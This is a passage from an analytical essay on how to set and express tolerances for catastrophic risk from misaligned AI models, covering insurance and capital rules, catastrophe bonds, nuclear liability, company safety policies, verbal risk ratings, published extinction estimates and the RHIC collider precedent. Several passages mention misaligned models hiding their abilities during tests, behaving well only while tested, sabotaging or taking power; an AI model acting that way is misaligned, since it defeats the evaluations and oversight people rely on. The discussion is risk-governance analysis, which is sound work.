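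An insurer that collected $39 million and held nothing else could not pay a $10 billion claim. Insurers therefore also estimate the yearly probability that losses will exceed a given amount. They often express it as a return period, which is 1 divided by the probability. The $10 billion loss has a return period of about 254 years, which is how long an insurer would wait on average for a disaster if it took on a new, equally risky model every year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives return periods of 100 and 250 years as common benchmarks for the largest loss that an insurer should reasonably expect from one catastrophe.

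Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover the loss that it would exceed in only one year in 200. Formally, the capital must equal the value-at-risk of the insurer's own funds (roughly, what it owns minus what it owes) at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, the legal text published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA. For existing business, the capital covers only unexpected losses, since premiums should already cover the expected ones.

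An insurer whose only business was the policy on the developer's model would pay nothing in 99.61% of years. That is more than 99.5%, so its loss at the 1-in-200 line would be zero and the rule would require no capital. If the credence were 2%, the first-year risk would be 0.79%, and the insurer would need almost the whole $10 billion. The jump happens at a credence of about 1.27%, although no assessor could reliably tell 1.2% from 1.3%.

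| Credence that the model is misaligned | First-year risk | Return period | Expected loss | Loss at the 1-in-200 line | Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 2,540 years | $3.9 million | $0 | $0.8 billion |
| 1% | 0.39% | 254 years | $39 million | $0 | $7.9 billion |
| 2% | 0.79% | 127 years | $79 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | 3.9% | 25 years | $390 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |

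The last column shows the expected shortfall, which the actuarial paper *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for Life Insurance Companies* considers as another basis for capital. It rises steadily with the credence because it depends on the size of the losses beyond the line.

A real insurer has other business, so the rule would require some extra capital even at a credence of 1%. The AI policy would use up 0.39 percentage points of the permitted 0.5%, leaving 0.11 points for all other policies. The insurer would have to hold enough capital to withstand a loss on those policies expected about once in 900 years, instead of once in 200. But the extra amount depends on the other risks it insures, such as hurricanes and car accidents, and would be the same whether the AI disaster cost $10 billion or $10 trillion.

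The 1-in-200 standard is meant to protect an insurer's customers against the insurer running out of money, not to set how much danger the public should tolerate. The yearly chance of failure it allows is 25 times HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people.

### Many customers, one model

Insurers can usually cover large totals because they pool many separate risks. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the developer's model and each buys a $1 million policy, so the total is again $10 billion. If each business had an independent 0.39% chance of a loss, the insurer would expect about 39 claims a year, and fewer than 60 in all but the worst year in 200. It could charge each customer about $3,900, plus expenses, and hold around $20 million in capital for bad years.

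If the losses come from one misaligned model, the businesses might all claim in the same year. The insurer's average cost would still be $39 million a year, but each year would bring either no claims or $10 billion in claims. Selling more policies would make the shared loss larger without making it less likely. The 1-in-200 rule would require the insurer to hold about $20 million if the claims were independent, but nothing if they all came from one shared fault.

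Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of linked claims from a single AI provider's mistake (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, November 2025). Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for over 80% of the AI models that businesses deploy.

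Trout and colleagues also mention some reasons for optimism. Each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build applications keep a rival provider's model as a backup. However, a backup mainly helps when a model stops working, and does little for a customer whose model has already transferred money or deleted records.

Insuring the developers directly would not restore the pool, because there are only a few of them, their models may resemble one another, and a fault may persist from one release to the next.

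### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

By November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broader of its two main forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The narrower form keeps cover for physical harm.

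These exclusions spread quickly. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions in general liability filings across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, so the count overstates how many customers have lost cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed them.

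Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is still in policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Those policies offer little protection against a catastrophe because their limits on each claim are low and, according to Trout, they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

Some insurers sell cover for AI, but only in small amounts. Munich Re offers a policy against model errors that pays up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026 carried by Hindustan Times. That is a two-hundredth of the $10 billion loss in the example. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. Anthropic similarly warned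 in its filing for a stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

The new policies may also exclude the cases that make people worry about misalignment. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. A developer that could explain its model well enough to satisfy the second kind of policy would probably think the model much less likely to be misaligned.

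Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents, agree on standards and test the systems they insure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market and would benefit from such growth. The case for testing is still good, because AI changes so fast that records of past claims soon go out of date, while simulated tasks let an insurer measure how often today's model makes mistakes. It is harder to know whether those tests would expose a model that behaved well only during testing.

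For disasters with no precedent, *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters assign each a probability and a cost. An underwriter who gave a misalignment scenario a yearly probability would be multiplying their credence that the model is misaligned by the chance that a misaligned model acts within the year, perhaps without stating either number. Asking for the two numbers separately would show whether underwriters disagreed about the model's goals or its opportunities. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot remove the deep uncertainty about such events.

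### The nuclear precedent

Insurers once faced a similar problem with nuclear power, a new technology with few past accidents and potentially enormous losses. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to an arrangement with three layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. A $10 billion accident would therefore cost insurers about $500 million, the industry about $9.5 billion, and the government nothing.

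The Act also caps operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). European countries in the Paris Convention also combine private and public money, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states jointly. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which gives these figures, warns that applying the model to AI could cause disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

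Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making the developer of a frontier model solely liable for a catastrophe, up to a legal cap, even if the developer was not at fault. It would have to insure against this liability. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would not make developers more careful, though it might lead them to scale back their activity.

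One reason to make the insurance compulsory is that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its model is misaligned, while its insurer thinks there is a 1% chance. The developer would put the expected first-year cost of a $10 billion disaster at $4 million, but the insurer would charge at least $39 million. Under compulsory insurance, the developer would have to pay this up front even if it disagreed.

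Having insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. According to Trout's later article, insurers can more than make up for this where a company had too little reason to be careful before it was insured, though a summary of that research on the Institute for Law & AI's website calls the danger real. The article recommends that governments require a large amount of cover for specific catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own jointly. An insurer owned by a single AI company would not satisfy the requirement for that company. American nuclear operators already have a mutual, whose members must join a body that inspects their plants.

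Critics doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout discusses an argument by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of cyber insurance, that cyber insurers have had great difficulty pricing the risk of individual companies. Trout replies that insurers can still charge by the scale of a company's operations and the sectors it serves. That would discourage a developer from deploying a risky model very widely, though it would do less to make the model safer.

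According to Trout, insurers price known dangers of uncertain size fairly well, but fail badly with dangers they have not thought of. Cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims in 2017, despite an attack that caused $3 billion in insured losses. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, however, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their coverage, which grounded aircraft and halted large building projects.

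Insurers are at least aware of misalignment as a danger. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated accident risks with surprising accuracy from very little data, which Trout and colleagues credit partly to the insurers' own engineers and inspections. But engineers can inspect the pumps and valves whose failure would cause a reactor accident, and insurers have no comparable way to inspect a model's goals. The nuclear record therefore supports the three-layer arrangement more than it supports the hope that an insurer could calculate the credence that a model is misaligned.

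### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also raise money by selling the risk to investors. Someone who buys a catastrophe bond puts up money in advance and receives interest for taking the risk. The investor gets the money back unless the catastrophe happens during the bond's term, in which case the insurer uses it to pay claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover losses too extreme for traditional insurance and push AI companies to adopt stricter safety standards. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a version for present-day AI in which investors would demand more interest from developers of riskier systems.

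Investors put up the full amount in advance, so the insurer need not worry about whether they can pay. This also makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors would know far less about a frontier model than its developer does, so someone would still have to assess the model before investors could price the bond.

### What a premium reveals about a credence

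If an insurer charged $39 million for $10 billion of cover against misalignment, and added nothing for costs or profit, its estimate of the first-year risk would be 0.39%. Many combinations of credence and hazard rate produce that figure, including some with the credences of 1% and 10% compared earlier. This one-year price sets a minimum of 0.39% for the credence, because the first-year risk can't exceed the credence, but it sets no maximum.

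With prices for two different terms, we could estimate the hazard rate and the credence in misalignment separately. In the example, the expected loss is $39 million for a one-year policy and $63 million for a policy that pays if the disaster happens at any time in two years. With a constant hazard rate h, the ratio of the second figure to the first is 1 + e^(−h). Here the ratio is about 1.61, which gives an h of 0.5. A misaligned model then has a 39% chance of acting within a year, and dividing the first-year risk by that chance gives a credence of 1%. Insurers that sell only one-year policies do not set a two-year price, but bonds with different terms could provide one.

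In practice, the premium also has to cover the cost of capital. Suppose the insurer sets aside the full $10 billion and its investors want an extra 5% a year for tying up their money. The premium would then be about $539 million, nearly fourteen times the expected loss. Someone who mistook the whole premium for expected loss would infer a credence of about 14%. Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of a risk, probably, according to Trout, to avoid winning business only because they underestimated it. A high premium can therefore reflect the insurer's uncertainty, even if its best estimate of the risk is low.

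Because current policies cap what they pay, their premiums contain little of the remaining information. For a policy that pays at most $50 million, the expected claim in the example is about $200,000 a year. The premium depends on how often the insurer expects losses of about $50 million or more, so it would be the same whether each disaster cost $50 million or $10 billion. Ordinary AI insurance also covers mistakes and misuse, so nobody could tell how much of the premium was for misalignment. The Hindustan Times describes even a small policy as evidence that an outsider has examined the risk. That is reasonable for everyday errors, but an insurer with only $50 million at stake has little reason to investigate whether the model might cause much larger losses.

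### Losses too large to pay

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout and colleagues put the health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. If an AI model helped to cause a pandemic of that size, $20 billion of cover would pay for about 0.2% of the harm, and the premium would reflect only that part.

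An insurer's own money also limits its losses. An insurer with $2 billion that promised $10 billion would lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss would be $8 million instead of $39 million. It could charge less than a better-funded rival, and its customers would bear the rest of the risk. Solvency rules exist to prevent this, but the 1-in-200 rule alone would not do so in the example, because the yearly probability of the loss is below 1 in 200.

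Insurance premiums don't reflect the risk of human extinction, because no one would be left to make a claim. Suppose two insurers agree that the first-year risk of disaster is 0.39%. One expects any disaster to cost $10 billion, so its expected loss is $39 million. The other thinks that three quarters of the risk is of human extinction, so its expected loss is only about $10 million. The more pessimistic insurer could therefore charge a quarter as much. Bond prices don't reflect extinction risk either, because investors who would lose everything whatever they owned have no reason to demand more interest for it.

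Some proposals try to make developers pay for these dangers in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts impose extra damages for smaller harms linked to an uninsurable catastrophe. Friedman (2025), in *Lawfare*, would hold frontier AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they have reason to monitor one another. Collective liability helps when one company could not pay alone, but not when nobody is left to bring a lawsuit.

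In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that suitable smaller harms may be hard to find and that courts would be guessing at the link. Trout proposes instead that the state act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on risk estimates drawn from regular, perhaps yearly, surveys of experts and developers. American nuclear operators, by contrast, paid a fee that depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower it.

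The survey would ask how likely a given disaster is within a stated period, for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. The fee depends heavily on that period. For the $10 billion disaster, the fee would be $39 million if the survey asked about one year, $63 million if it asked about two, and close to $100 million if the developer published the model's weights and the survey set no end date. Since the developer pays only once per training run, the survey should cover the model's whole time in use.

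Developers would want to report low risks to keep their fees down. Trout would leave a developer's own answers out of the calculation of its fee and reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if each respondent expects most of the others to be honest. But honest experts can all be wrong, and Trout acknowledges the method needs more testing.

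Even a government could not pay compensation after human extinction, so a fee for that risk would be a tax, which the state could spend on safety research. The government would have to choose a value for the loss and take the probability from the survey, so the fee would not be independent evidence that either number was right.

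## The case for capability thresholds and verbal ratings instead of probabilities

A yearly limit, a limit on each release and an insurance premium all require somebody to state how likely a misaligned model is to cause a disaster. In their published safety policies, the large AI companies instead set capability thresholds and describe the remaining risk in words such as "low".

### Reasons to give no number

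One reason is that nobody can check the probability estimates. A car insurer can compare its forecasts with the accidents that happen, but no one has a record of how often past models turned out to have catastrophic goals. An assessor who puts the chance of misalignment at 1% can't show that this is more accurate than 0.1%. If the limit lies between the two, whether the developer may release the model depends on who assesses it. This is why Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on capability thresholds.

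A numerical limit also gives a developer a reason to pick the lowest estimate it can defend. The model in the worked example had a lifetime risk of 0.63%, or 63 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer got that figure by multiplying three factors: the chance that the model is misaligned, the chance that a misaligned model attempts a disaster, and the chance that the safeguards fail. Dividing each factor by four would bring the product just under the limit. Honest assessors disagree by more than a factor of four on all three, so an outsider could hardly prove that the developer had cheated. This argument is based only on incentives, because the leading AI companies have not yet had to meet such a limit.

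Capabilities are easier to observe than misalignment. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is reached when, for several months, generational improvements take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. A similar threshold from Anthropic includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. Two people whose estimates of the probability of misalignment differ by a factor of a hundred could still agree on whether progress had reached that rate.

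If a capability test shows that a model is too weak to cause a disaster, its hazard rate and lifetime risk are zero, whatever its probability of misalignment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic accepts this kind of argument while the danger is merely plausible. Once the danger is harder to rule out, the company expects to need other evidence too, including evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Someone then has to judge how likely the model is to have harmful goals, which the capability threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

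Capability tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A misaligned model might also hide its abilities during a test. And companies can move a threshold that becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft safety policy contained specific capability thresholds, which its Grok 4 model had exceeded in tests of hacking ability. The final version of August 2025 left them out, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

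*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to do without a probability. It argues that no one can fully align a robot that keeps learning, so the remaining misalignment is acceptable only if the risk from it is limited and justified, and the assessment of that risk stays open to revision. The paper compares this to a playground, where children will fall but a good designer makes sure that they fall a short way onto soft ground. The designer doesn't need to know how often children fall, because no fall can do much harm. For an AI model that could kill thousands of people, a developer would need an equally firm cap on the harm before it could ignore the probability of misalignment.

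### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed current example of a company managing misalignment risk without a probability. It sets a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A system reaches the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make "a strong argument" that the system will not do this. The definition refers to odds, but the policy does not specify how large an increase is substantial or how sure the developer must be.

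Anthropic chose arguments over fixed requirements because it could not specify in advance which tests or safeguards would be enough. It admits the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. It introduced these reports as documents that "quantify risk", but it has given its overall ratings of misalignment risk in words.

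| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Its latest models, including an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for later reports, gave the first rating. Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the April rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change to "low", which Anthropic attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents.

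The series of ratings shows that Anthropic thinks the risk is rising, and the company raised the rating itself even though a worse rating was not good publicity. But the series doesn't show whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. The ratings also have no reference period, so nobody can compare them with HSE's yearly limit or with a limit on each release. Nor can verbal ratings be added, so nobody can say whether ten models with a "very low" risk have a "low" risk between them.

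The wording of the August report is compatible with very different levels of risk. Anthropic writes the expected harm as a sum over several kinds of misalignment, each a product of three factors, including how likely that kind is and how likely the company is to prevent the harm. It then argues, mostly in words, that enough of the factors are low. If all three factors are "low", their product is 1 in 1,000 if the word means 10%, and 1 in 1,000,000 if it means 1%.

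The change in rating had no automatic effect. Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for implementing it decide whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing its AI development broadly. A numerical limit would at least have shown whether the company had exceeded a level of risk it had set in advance.

### How twelve company policies compare

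In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, graded the safety policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency. The policies scored between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%.

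None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies did better at describing the harm they wanted to avoid. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, but it set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

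Google DeepMind's policy includes "critical capability levels" for misalignment, which concern a model's ability to reason about how to achieve its own ends, but it doesn't set a risk tolerance for them. The company wrote that these levels were exploratory and for illustration only, so "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". OpenAI, by contrast, promised to halt development at its critical thresholds until it had adequate safeguards. It also listed properties that a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out certain tasks by itself, but the researchers found these too vague to measure.

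The SaferAI team took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which their colleagues wrote and which recommends numerical tolerances. A company that rejects that recommendation will score badly on this part however careful it is. The team also graded only what the policies promised, so the scores don't account for good unpublished practices or broken promises. The finding that no policy combined a probability with a severity does not depend on the scoring, although some policies have changed since. The team evaluated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, but the thresholds in the current version have no probabilities either.

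### What the laws define

Some frontier AI laws give a number for the harm but describe its probability in words. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. HSE's criterion for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, referred to an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027.

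The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but they may do so in words. The code does not specify a death toll or a probability as a limit, and companies set their own criteria for which risks to accept.

California's law also discourages precise promises. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to keep the risk of each release below 1 in 10,000, a prosecutor would have something definite to test. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep the risk "low". Companies that don't report a number therefore have an incentive to choose words that nobody can show to be false, much as companies that do report one have an incentive to make it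 low.

### Why published estimates differ so much

People who do state numbers disagree widely. Many use "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. It adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts them at 99% or higher.

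The table lists estimates for which the event is reasonably clear. The first three come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate in public. Gan used the AI Futures Project's figure as an illustrative input.

| Source and date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
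| Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, as reported in September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI irreversibly takes power from humans | An 18-month period of full-speed development | 75% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | This century | About 3% |
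| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, as cited in 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given | 10% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 5% |
| Survey of 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | 21.5% |

The tournament figure and the 21.5% come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives the figures for the Expert Survey and the panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the panel's event as AI directly causing the deaths.

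Some of the largest gaps between estimates exist because the estimates are for different events. The AI Futures Project's 75% applies only if AI development goes through a period of rapid, unregulated progress. Someone who accepted that figure and saw a 13% chance of such a period within ten years would put the overall chance of an AI takeover at about 10%. If only half of takeovers led to extinction, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 27% chance of the rapid period. One person could therefore hold both Hubinger's 10% and the project's 75%.

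The size of the disaster matters as much. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the million deaths in the 2025 survey, which also counted a loss of $100 billion without any deaths. This difference helps explain why the survey's figure for five years is higher than the panel's figure for the rest of the century.

Other disagreements are real. Hubinger put the probability that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, while the panel gave a 5% probability to AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Extinction within ten years would also count as the panel's event, so the panel's figure should be the higher one. Instead, it is lower by at least a factor of two.

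Converting the two estimates to yearly rates widens the gap between them. With a constant hazard rate, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly 15 times the 0.07% a year implied by 5% over the 74 years to 2100. A constant rate is a crude assumption, because most forecasters who expect a catastrophe expect it around the time AI overtakes human experts. Even so, estimates that cover different periods can look closer together or further apart than they really are.

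The way a survey asks its question also affects the answers. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to spread probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. People who have to fill in five boxes may put some probability in each, which would inflate the figure for the rarest outcome. The researchers describe the results as summaries of what experts believe and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

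All these figures concern AI as a whole, not the probability that a particular model is misaligned. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of Anthropic's pilot report, which rated the risk from its 2025 models as very low. That rating is consistent with his estimate for the next decade if most of the danger comes from later models. If three companies each release two models a year for ten years, splitting a 10% risk equally among the 60 releases gives about 0.18% for each, or 18 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. The figure for a model released this year could be far lower if later models are much more dangerous.

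The spread strengthens the case against basing the decision to release a model on one person's estimate. Numbers can also mislead the public. Axios points out that a researcher may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside the labs hear a risk they would never accept from an aircraft. But the same disagreement exists when companies use words, and it can be harder to notice when two assessors both say "low" than when one says 10% and the other says 5%.

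### The tolerance a company leaves unstated

A company that gives no limit still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model. The SaferAI researchers argue that such a company sets its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. They add that stating a tolerance lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. If a developer had promised a lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000 last year and allowed 1 in 1,000 this year, everyone could see the change. A developer that had promised only "strong" safeguards could weaken its standard by the same amount without changing the wording.

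A defender of verbal ratings can answer that every decision implies a number, even the decision to cross a road, and that working out the number rarely improves the decision. An invented figure might do harm if managers came to trust it. This is a fair objection to false precision in an estimate, but a weaker objection to stating a limit. A developer can set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the lifetime risk of any model it releases without claiming to know its current model's risk within a factor of ten. It could release the model if its estimated range ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, but would have to do more work first if the range ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

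Companies could also keep their verbal ratings and define each one as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this in its reports, where "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. Definitions matter because most people would take a "very unlikely" catastrophe to have a probability far below 10%. If Anthropic defined "very low" and "low" as ranges of lifetime risk, readers could compare its ratings with those of other companies and with limits in other industries.

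### Outside assessors

Independent assessors would address the incentive to understate the risk. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviewers. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they should have reasons to be candid, so their income shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies. They receive the report with few or no redactions, and the company asks them to publish comments on its reasoning within 30 days. The policy requires a review only when a report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that oversees the company can request one at other times. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

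Early reviews show that outsiders are willing to disagree with a developer's ratings. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments from early 2026. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it found several supporting claims weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the danger of AI automating research. Reviewers can evidently examine an argument closely without being given a probability. But METR's agreement on misalignment doesn't show that it and Anthropic had similar probabilities in mind, since one might have meant 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000.

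Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. The AI Futures Project's assessors, described earlier, would go further and estimate probabilities, which the government would average.

Independence doesn't make an estimate accurate, so a regulator would still have to decide how to combine estimates from assessors who disagree. Suppose three assessors put the lifetime risk of a model at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The average is about 0.7%, almost all of it from the highest estimate, while the middle estimate is 0.1%. Under a limit of 0.5%, the developer could release the model if the regulator used the middle estimate but not if it used the average. Averaging would let an assessor who wanted to block a release do so by giving a very high figure, but using the middle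 estimate would ignore a well-founded warning from a single expert.

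## Whether a limit on accident frequency can govern a degree of belief

Even if every assessor agreed that a model had a lifetime risk of 0.63%, a regulator would still have to justify applying a limit drawn from industrial accidents. Someone might object that such a limit is meaningless for uncertainty about a single model. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year applies to sites that operate year after year. If Britain had 1,000 independent sites exactly at the limit, there would be a major accident about once every five years on average, and HSE could eventually tell from the record whether the operators' estimates were right. A credence about one model implies no such series of accidents. The model's risk was either zero all along or far above 1%, depending on whether it is misaligned.

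The opposing answer is that regulators already mix frequencies with degrees of belief. HSE's accident estimates rested partly on expert judgement, and the limits on single rocket launches and on running a reactor during repairs apply to acts that happen once. A regulator also rules on many one-off projects. If it approves 100 unrelated projects, each with a 1% chance of hiding a fatal flaw, it should expect about one to have the flaw, even though each project either has it or does not. A limit on credences therefore limits the number of disasters across all the projects, if the assessors' credences are accurate.

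Particle physicists, space scientists and aircraft engineers have all had to set or meet limits on a danger that depended on a fixed but unknown fact.

### Colliders and an unknown fact of physics

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. A long-lived strangelet with a negative charge could attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

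The laws of physics determine whether such strangelets can exist. If they can't, the collider could run forever without this danger, but if they can, each collision would have some chance of producing one. Like the risk from a misaligned model, this risk therefore combined a credence about a fixed fact with a rate of disaster if that fact was unfavorable.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for evidence in collisions between heavy cosmic-ray nuclei in space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would collect in the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often. The three physicists concluded that one collision at RHIC had less than a 1 in 10 billion billion chance of producing a dangerous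 strangelet. At about 20 billion collisions a year, the risk was below 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

Dar and colleagues added that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this was a mistake. If the true risk equalled the bound, running the collider for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

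Brookhaven relied on a review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* stated the risk as one probability for the collider's whole ten-year life, much as a limit on each release would require one probability for an AI model. The physicists bounded the risk using the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. The tightness of that bound depended on their assumptions about how strangelets would form.

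Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

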